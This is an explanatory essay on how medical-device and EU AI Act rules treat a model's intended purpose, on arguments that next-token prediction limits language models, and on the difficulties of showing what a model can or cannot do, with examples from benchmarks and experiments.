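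The FDA will still regulate software that gives advice in emergencies. It will not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because it assumes a doctor would have no time to check the reasoning. Weissman told Penn LDI that this assumption lacks good evidence and that nobody has clearly defined a time-critical emergency. Still, most of what GPT-4 did wrong in his study would also be wrong under the new guidance.

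The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. This matters for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched the same month. Users can upload their health records. OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

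*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by two student authors, argues that this disclaimer should not keep ChatGPT Health outside the FDA's authority. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and people will predictably use the new product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built in safeguards against this, the paper argues, the omission is part of the product's design and therefore evidence of intent.

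The product's access to health records is better evidence that OpenAI intended it for diagnosis than its missing safeguards are. A medical encyclopedia doesn't stop readers from diagnosing themselves either, but it describes diseases only in general. OpenAI built its product to read a person's records and comment on that person's health. Explaining a test result is not necessarily diagnosing a disease, though, so the FDA would have to look at the answers users actually get.

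The Petrie-Flom Center article contrasts ChatGPT Health with Amazon's Health AI, which has ties to a regulated health care provider. According to the article, the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model that acts as a therapist should face medical regulation, whatever its developer calls it.

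### Purpose and generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with a particular purpose and for general-purpose models. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider (roughly, the developer or seller) intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The Act's strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

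This definition is close to one of the five ways of fixing a model's scope, which is to go by what its developers put in writing. Both have the weakness that a provider of a general model may not specify a particular purpose.

The Act therefore defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many products. The definition applies however the provider markets the model. It also mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means the right answers come from the data themselves, as in next-token prediction. The Act thus treats this kind of training as a way to produce models with many uses.

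"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

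For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. GPT-2 would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to reach it, or roughly a thousand passes through its 40 GB of text. Yet an introductory passage of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of such training should count as general, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. It did most tasks badly, though, so the requirement to perform tasks "competently" might still exclude it.

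The threshold is only a guide. Under the guidelines, some models are not general-purpose even if their training exceeds the threshold, such as those that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or simulate the weather. A speech transcriber generates language, but it does only one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at many tasks.

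Providers of general-purpose models have duties that do not depend on any one use. For example, they must document the model and, generally, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must also assess risks and take security measures. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold.

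If a company sells another company's general chatbot to hospitals for triaging emergency patients, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the seller then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the main legal duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that builds its own triage system on a general model is responsible for that system from the start.

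The hospital supplier then has to show that a model it did not train is safe for this purpose. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines the same difficulty under Europe's separate law on medical devices. A maker normally starts from a medical purpose and designs a device to meet it, but someone who adapts a general model starts with the finished model and has to work out how it could fail at the new task.

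### Disclaimers and responsibility

American and European rules can differ on the intended use of the same product. A general chatbot's terms might say that it is not for diagnosis, even though its developer knows that many people use it for that. The FDA could weigh this knowledge together with the chatbot's design and advertising, and conclude that diagnosis is an intended use. Under the EU's definition, users' behavior alone would not change the purpose that the provider specified. The provider would still have the duties that apply to general-purpose models, but those do not include clinically testing the model's diagnoses.

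One objection to the European definition is that it lets companies choose their own scope. General models come with disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them that way, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes. A company can profit from this use without having to show that the advice is safe. However, advertisements also count toward intended use, so a provider that promotes its chatbot as a diagnostician cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service.

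American law defines intent broadly and gives disclaimers less weight, but this does little to help patients if the FDA decides not to enforce it.

Defenders of disclaimers usually argue that developers cannot be responsible for everything a general model might do. The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific use, based on evidence for that use. If every possible medical question counted as an intended use, a developer would need evidence about thousands of conditions before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators might instead authorise a model for "generalized" decision support, or assess the company rather than each product. They concede that nobody knows how best to judge the safety of a model with so many uses.

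This reply is a good argument against holding a developer responsible for every possible use, but it is much weaker for a use that the developer knows is common and has built features to support, such as reading health records. Under the American rule, that knowledge and those features are already evidence of intent, so regulators can hold the developer responsible for medical advice without also holding it responsible for everything else its model can write.

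The harder case is a general chatbot with no health features, whose developer knows that people ask it for diagnoses and sincerely wants them to stop. Weissman's study suggests that in 2024 such a developer could not rely on instructions to the model. The apparent filter on Llama-3 blocked every device-like answer about preventive care but let through about half of the answers in emergencies. The main test in the preprint took only 75 answers from each model. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to measure and publish how often its model gives device-like answers despite the disclaimer.

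## Arguments that next-token prediction sets a limit

A disclaimer covers what people should use a model for. Some critics go further and infer a model's abilities from its purpose. In 2020 Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti reported that GPT-3 had failed their tests of mathematics, semantics and ethics, and called this a reminder that it "does not do what it is not supposed to do". *Imitating Imitation* replied that the mathematics test targeted a known weakness in calculation. The inference would be doubtful even with a better test, because GPT-3 made websites although nobody had trained it to. To show that a model can't do something, a critic has to find an obstacle in the training, the network or the text.

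### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention from the expression. These intentions concern things outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation between expressions and intentions, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains only the expressions.

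Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, although it knows no English and has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus sends some general praise that has worked before. When a bear chases her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help, because it can't connect the words to bears and sticks.

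Bender and Koller (2020) asked GPT-2 what someone should do if chased by a bear with only sticks to hand. One of its five answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Their paper, "Climbing towards NLU", concludes that the arithmetic problem is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

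That prediction failed the same year. GPT-3, trained only to predict the next token, got most two-digit additions right without any examples in the prompt. Bender and Koller had assumed that a system without meaning would have to memorise an endless list of responses to keep up with new messages. But models turned out to add using a collection of rough rules that also work on sums they have never seen.

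Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to today's assistants, so their bear example is a poor test of them. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from data in which people have marked how texts relate to each other, and post-training uses data of this kind. Ordinary web data raises a similar problem for their argument. They imagine a model that reads all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to run one. They concede that some of this code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, but say that only a learner designed to recognise such tests could use them. GPT-2 gives us reason to doubt this, because it learned to translate to some extent even though nobody designed it to recognise the translations scattered through its training text.

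The remaining claim is about understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the conclusion follows from how understanding is defined. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics treat understanding as one thing, though the word has several senses. It says that text is obviously enough for structural knowledge of a language but obviously not for acting in the world, which also takes motor skills.

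Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how little the claim rules out. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarises them as holding that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. But if they can reclassify each success as something that never needed understanding, nobody can say in advance which questions would expose it.

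*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the idea that text contains no link to the world. Language models and vision models both turn their inputs into long lists of numbers, and a simple linear formula can convert one model's lists into close matches for the other's, even when the models were trained separately. The arrangement of words in text therefore seems to reflect something about how things look. This evidence is only suggestive, because researchers usually fit the formula to matched pairs of words and pictures, and those pairs supply the link that Bender and Koller say is missing.

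### Errors that build up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a more mathematical argument in 2023, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, then the chance that a text of *n* tokens contains no errors is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every token is correct is 13% for 200 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. For even odds of 1,000 correct tokens, the error rate would have to be below 0.07%. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves a version of this for problems that repeat the same operation. Failure becomes almost certain as the problem grows, provided that errors are independent and a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck.

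The same formula described errors in carrying digits in long sums fairly well. Whether it describes text in general depends on what counts as an error and whether a model can recover from one.

LeCun's version treats an answer with one wrong token as a failure, but *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accepts any output within a chosen distance of the right one. For code, that distance might be the number of failed tests. At an error rate of 1%, a text of 1,000 tokens will almost never be perfect, but the chance that it has at most 20 wrong tokens is over 99%. Twenty wrong tokens could ruin a proof but could hardly matter in a first draft of an essay. *Beyond Exponential Decay* adds that some tokens matter much more for the later text than others. If only 50 of the 1,000 were critical, all 50 would be right 61% of the time.

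*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that a model can't roll back an early error by itself. It is true that a model normally can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that a step was wrong and do it again. Suppose it introduces an error at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance at each step of fixing an existing one. In the long run it will be free of uncorrected errors

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

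of the time, however long the text gets.

Errors can also encourage more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* includes a simple model in which the probability of failure at step *t* is roughly

*q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1),

where *q* is the failure rate with no earlier mistakes and *c* is the influence of each earlier one. If *q* is 0.1% and *c* is 0.01, the failure rate is still under 0.3% at step 100 but reaches 14% at step 500. The researchers did not fit this formula to data, so it shows only that dependence between errors doesn't always help.

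*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports an effect of this sort in multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so mistakes earlier in the answer shouldn't affect it. Yet models predicted it better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model that has made a mistake may continue as if the answer were meant to be wrong. This weakness does come from the objective, as does Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs.

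Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the simple formula. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. If it wrote 10 million of those tokens itself and any wrong token would have been fatal, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 8 million to succeed 30% of the time. It is much more likely that it made many mistakes and recovered, helped by tools that show when a command has failed. Length still made the task harder, since most attempts ended before the last step.

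In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make a different objection. The formula assumes that the model has already learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional mistakes. In that case, a separate program could check the output and go back when it finds a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the more serious possibility is that training never teaches the model to predict some tokens at all.

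### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A common objection is that a system that writes one token at a time can't produce anything that needs a plan. Part of the answer is that multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens, each given the ones before it, gives the probability of the whole text. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including texts by people who planned every word. But calculating one of those probabilities might take a great deal of computation. For example, in Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, predicting the first token after a product can require factoring it.

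A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does many calculations in parallel. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. Following the ball takes one small step per swap, but the model has the same number of layers for 5,000 swaps as for five. Mathematical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal implies that no single transformer can solve this problem in one pass for every number of swaps, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

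If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it can read its last note and work out only the next swap. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that writing out steps expands what a transformer can compute. The limit therefore applies to a model that has to answer immediately, as when GPT-3 had to give the result of a long sum without writing out the steps.

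This limit comes from the architecture rather than the objective. A transformer trained by reinforcement learning has the same number of layers, so it can't follow the cups in one pass either. An older type of network, which updates an internal state after every token, could follow them, and developers can train it on next-token prediction too.

The architecture may cause other errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many mistakes to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. When a long input contains many similar tokens, such as the digits of a large number, attention may not pick out the right one. The paper's formula for the error rate matched several experiments, including some in which the prompt spelled out the method to use. On this account, the models could have had the right method and still made mistakes because attention picked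 out the wrong digit.

The effect of the objective here depends mainly on the training text. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that next-token training can teach some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks if the examples include the steps. But people often publish an answer without the steps. A model trained on such text is rewarded for reaching the answer in one pass, even when that is the hardest way to reach it.

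### Training on the correct answer so far

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the puzzle of finding a path out from the centre of a graph. On this puzzle, next-token training teaches a model to look up each node from the one before, but not to choose the first step. They attribute this failure to teacher forcing, in which the model is always given the correct beginning of an answer during training, even if it would have written something different.

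They trained the models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs with the same layout. To confirm that the models were using the shortcut, they started each one on a random path instead of the correct path. The models followed that random path to its end at least 95% of the time, except on the widest graphs, where training itself was difficult.

The researchers then tried two changes. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the visible part of the answer with meaningless tokens, so the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. Separately, they kept ordinary next-token training but wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. The table shows the percentage of new graphs that the largest GPT-2 model in the experiment solved. Path lengths include the centre.

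| Graph | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Next-token training, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Ordinary training did about as well as choosing a path at random. Mamba, a network with a different design from the transformer, failed in the same way, so the architecture did not cause the failure. A small transformer that was given the first step completed even paths of 40 nodes almost perfectly, so the failure did not come from errors building up along the path either.

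The last column shows that next-token prediction solved every version of the puzzle once the answer came in a convenient order. The failure therefore comes from combining the objective with text in which an early token depends on later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories are like this, because an author may decide on the ending before writing the conflict that leads to it. They expect a model trained only on novels to invent arbitrary twists and then force an explanation. They call this a conjecture, and acknowledge that they did not test very large models or show that the problem affects ordinary text. Web text also includes outlines, reviews and plot summaries, which may give the ending first.

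Later work has confirmed the failure and improved on the remedy. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the original remedy did not work consistently. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100%. The latter still wrote one token at a time when tested, so only the training had changed.

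Predicting a few extra tokens isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results from training a model to also predict its own internal state.

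Huang and colleagues also removed the shortcut by using graphs that branch at every node. Next-token training then worked, and it improved with more data and larger models, though predicting several tokens usually still did better. The advantage varied by task. On puzzles where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

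*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from correct answers to original ones, such as the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, although it comes last. In one of the paper's tasks, the training data list two children and then their parent, and the model has to produce new combinations that fit the same family tree. The easy way is to choose a parent and then two of its children. But a next-token learner sees both children before it has to name the parent, so it learns to look the parent up and never learns to choose the parent first. It then has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, that means learning about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings instead of 5,000 links between parents and children.

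Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by how many of their outputs were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. On this task and a similar one, training a 2-billion-parameter model to predict the whole answer at once raised the score almost fivefold. The next-token models lost points mostly because they repeated their training examples. Small transformers gained little or nothing from whole-answer training, and the researchers describe the problem as a need for more data rather than an impossibility. They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning.

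These experiments are the best evidence that the objective itself can prevent a model from learning something. But the remedies are just as generic, since predicting several tokens isn't specific to any task either. Some developers already use them. According to Huang and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict more than one token ahead.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

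In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked what tendencies next-token prediction would give a model, rather than what it would prevent. They expected a model trained to predict likely text to do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant.

Researchers tested models on simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but the models were less accurate when the correct answer was an improbable string of words.

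A little probability theory shows how this could happen. Suppose the coded letters make the right word 20 times as plausible as some wrong one, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that position. Combining the two gives odds of

20 × 1/100 = 1/5,

so the model favours the wrong word by five to one. This is a good way to read a message full of typing errors. It is a bad way to decode a cipher, where the letters settle the answer and the reader should ignore how common the words are.

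McCoy and colleagues also argue that models do better on tasks that are common in their training text. GPT-3's success with familiar long numbers such as 12345678 fits this pattern. But Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that rarity can't explain every failure, because their models failed at the path puzzle after training on a great many examples of it.

McCoy's group later repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text. Reinforcement learning had apparently weakened this effect without removing it. Since o1 dates from 2024, the result is only a rough guide to how strong the effect is in current models.

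### "Just" a next-token predictor

People often sum up these limits by saying that a large language model (LLM) "just" predicts the next token. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan defends part of this description. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as calling it "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But Shanahan adds that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so for him the description does not imply that the model lacks an ability.

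Grzankowski and colleagues reply that one could also call the model "just" a number cruncher, since it makes its predictions by arithmetic. Nobody describes it only that way, because developers adjusted its numbers to make it good at predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, they argue, a model that developers then train to answer questions is more than a token predictor.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and people also use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have changed the formula for that purpose. They conclude that WD-40 is still just a water displacer.

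The comparison works for assistants but not for base models. Nobody adjusted GPT-2 to make it better at translating, so by this test it was a token predictor that people happened to use for translation. It still translated some French, so even if GPT-2 was made to be "just" a token predictor, its abilities can't be inferred from that description.

Their other argument also applies to base models. Suppose one system answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why only one of them can describe how to whisk an egg. Explaining the difference requires describing what each has learned about how words relate to one another. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to biology, where following the copying of individual genes doesn't explain how a whole organism develops.

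This is a good reason to avoid "just" when explaining a particular success or failure. But the training objective still matters, because McCoy's cipher results don't make sense without knowing that the models learned by predicting likely text.

### What the arguments predict about one task

The arguments differ most in their predictions about a task that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a model has to decode a message of 1,000 random letters, each moved 13 places along the alphabet.

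LeCun's formula predicts how quickly perfect answers become rarer as answers get longer, given the error rate on short ones. If a model checks its work and its accuracy falls more slowly than predicted, the formula's assumption that errors are independent is wrong.

Merrill and Sabharwal's work gives no reason to expect failure, because the model can decode each letter separately, without a long chain of steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument gives none either, because no letter of the answer depends on a later one. Their argument would give a reason to expect failure if each letter of the code depended on the whole rest of the message.

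The most specific prediction follows from McCoy's argument. The model should make more mistakes on a message of random letters than on an English message of the same length, and some of those mistakes should turn the random letters into real words.

Bender and Koller's argument makes no clear prediction. If the model decoded every letter correctly, they could say that the task involved only form.

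## What it takes to show that a model can or cannot do something

Anyone could run the cipher test on a current model, but the result would show little unless people agreed on what counts as being able to decode a message. A model may get a single answer right by luck or wrong because the prompt was badly worded.

### Two definitions of capability

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning can mean writing a better prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data.

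One of their experiments shows why observing what a model does isn't enough to determine what it can do. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the computer asks for the values of both unknowns before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. The prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, but the examples led it to ask a question first. A better prompt would probably have fixed this, so by their definition Gopher was capable of answering directly.

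Drawing on philosophical work about abilities, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. This matches how we talk about people, since we say a pianist can play the piano even while she is asleep. It also accounts for Codex, which wrote worse code after a buggy prompt than it was able to write. But it is hard to say what counts as trying for a program, especially for a base model, whose wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one.

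Shah and colleagues' comparison with learning from scratch matters because enough training can teach a network almost anything. Codex, for example, started from a GPT model but learned to program mostly from further training on code. It would be misleading to say that the GPT model could already write the same programs and that the further training only brought this out.

Both definitions also need a success rate, since "well" and "reliably" are vague. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. A model counts as unable to solve the problem if the probability is below the first threshold, which is close to zero. It has the capability if the probability is above the second, so a lucky guess isn't enough. Many results fall in between, as with the reasoning model that got 14% of six-digit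 multiplications in base 7 right on its first attempt. The second threshold should depend on the use, because a 14% success rate is valuable if the user can easily check each answer but dangerous if nobody checks.

### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

A model can do something if it succeeds reliably under some reasonable set of conditions, so a tester needs to find only one such set to show that it can. To show that it cannot, the tester would have to rule out every such set, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has tried. Trying to bring out an ability through prompting, tuning or tools is called elicitation, and a failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that the elicitation was thorough.

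Even with a fixed prompt, failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model with a 3% success rate will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 failures, a tester can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3%. The failures also don't show how the model would do with a different prompt.

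Successes need repeating too, though fewer attempts are often enough. A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten answers in a row right, so ten successes are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. To be equally confident that the rate is at least 95%, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. But even one correct answer practically rules out guessing if the task is to multiply two random nine-digit numbers, whereas a random guess on a question with four options has a one in four chance of being right.

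A mathematical proof can sometimes support, without any testing, the claim that a model cannot do something, but only under the conditions the proof states. For example, the proof may apply only when the model must track a ball hidden under shuffled cups in a single pass.

### What can spoil a success

The most familiar problem is contamination, where the training data contained the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one by writing a fix that passes the benchmark's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that reproduces a published fix may pass the tests without being able to fix a new bug.

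A model can also answer from memory when the test item is new. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell what a neural network had learned by reading its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He trained small image classifiers for the test, so the model can't have seen their weights before. He gave Claude each network's roughly 125,000 weights as text, with no tools to analyze them, and asked which dataset the network had learned from. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Claude answered correctly, with 90% and 92% confidence.

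The model also answered "CIFAR-10" for all three networks trained on photos of fast food, which makes this apparent success less impressive. Ahmed then reordered one CIFAR-10 network's outputs without changing its accuracy. The model correctly worked out from the numbers which four outputs belonged together, but it named them from memory, using CIFAR-10's usual order. It labeled the car and truck outputs as deer and horse, and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. Ahmed ran most of his tests only once, so they don't show how often this happens. But a tester can check for it as Ahmed did, by changing whatever memory would rely on and leaving the task otherwise the same, much as Willison would ask for other animals on other vehicles.

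When a model uses a tool, such as a calculator or the separate image generator that ChatGPT used in 2023, a success shows only what the model and the tool can do together.

Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is even when nobody retries a prompt. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts and 1,000 people each try once, about five will see it succeed, and they are the most likely to post the result.

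### What can spoil a failure

Bad prompts are the easiest cause of failure to find, because a tester can try other prompts. Solved examples usually help, but in Gopher's case they caused the failure.

Missing tools can make a task harder than the tester intended. Ahmed found no sign that Claude Opus 5.5 followed signals through the middle layers of the networks, but he points out that doing this by hand for 125,000 weights in one reply may be impossible for any reader. His result doesn't show that the model would fail if it could run code.

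Test items can also be faulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a single item, since the item's wording may be ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. It recommends looking for a stable pattern across similar items. This helps when faults are isolated, but not when many items share the same fault.

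OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could write a correct fix for every problem and still score as low as 84%. Faulty tests are probably less common among the problems OpenAI did not examine, because it had picked the ones with the most failures. The benchmark could thus make a model look better than it was on problems it had memorised, and worse on problems with faulty tests.

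A benchmark can also include tasks that are impossible under its own rules. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave models 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing neural networks. They checked that each task had a known solution, and 39 met their standard. But for half of the 42, the known solution used something the models did not have, such as ordinary training on example prompts. A low score on one of these tasks may mean only that the model lacked the access it needed.

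The benchmark's rules lowered some scores. Any run that its software flags for a possible violation scores zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any flagged runs when the paper appeared. DeepSeek v4-flash had 13 of its 42 runs flagged, so its overall score of 0.215 out of 1 may reflect the flags as much as its skill. Marasini and colleagues describe all their scores as lower bounds.

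### Two scores on the same day

A change of harness can affect a score as much as a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all solvable by people, in which the player has to work out the rules by exploring. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps available from earlier in a long task. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, gave only the higher score in its launch coverage and wrote that Astra had completely saturated the benchmark.

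Both scores are correct. If the foundation had used only its standard harness, people might have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't solve more than a third of the benchmark. But the 99.9% score doesn't show how well Astra would do in software without those features, which a company building its own product on the model would need to know.

The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare different developers' models. That is reasonable for comparing how models perform under equal conditions, but less helpful for finding out which model is capable of more, because the harness may suit one model better than another.

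What the special harness contributes also matters. If it only preserves the model's own notes, the model deserves the credit for solving the puzzles, but if it contained hints, whoever wrote them would deserve part of the credit.

### Editing the weights of a small model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a result that needs several of these checks. As they describe in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, by changing its weights directly instead of training it. Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

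The result supports two separate claims: that Qwen was capable of more mathematics than its first score suggested, and that Astra can repair a network by editing its weights.

IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, explains that Qwen tended to repeat the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Astra traced this to a pattern that Qwen's 15th and 19th layers were writing into its calculations, and weakened that pattern. The table shows the results before and after the edit.

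| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93 | 33.1 |
| Score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |

The share of MATH-500 answers that ended before the limit rose more than ninefold, from about 7% to 67%, while the score rose sixfold. The increase in finished answers is therefore enough to account for the whole gain in score. Thomas points out in *Une IA modifie directement Qwen* that a model can score equally low because it can't solve the problems or because it fails to deliver its answers.

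The small size of the edit is weaker evidence that it taught Qwen nothing new. At two bytes per weight, the changed weights hold about 262 kilobytes, more than enough to store the answers to 500 problems. The improvement on IFEval is better evidence, because stored answers to mathematics problems would not help a model follow instructions.

The MIT researchers also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely got stuck in loops. Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain of four or five problems. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause for Astra to fix. The method could remove an obstacle to a skill, but this result doesn't show that it could add a skill the model lacked.

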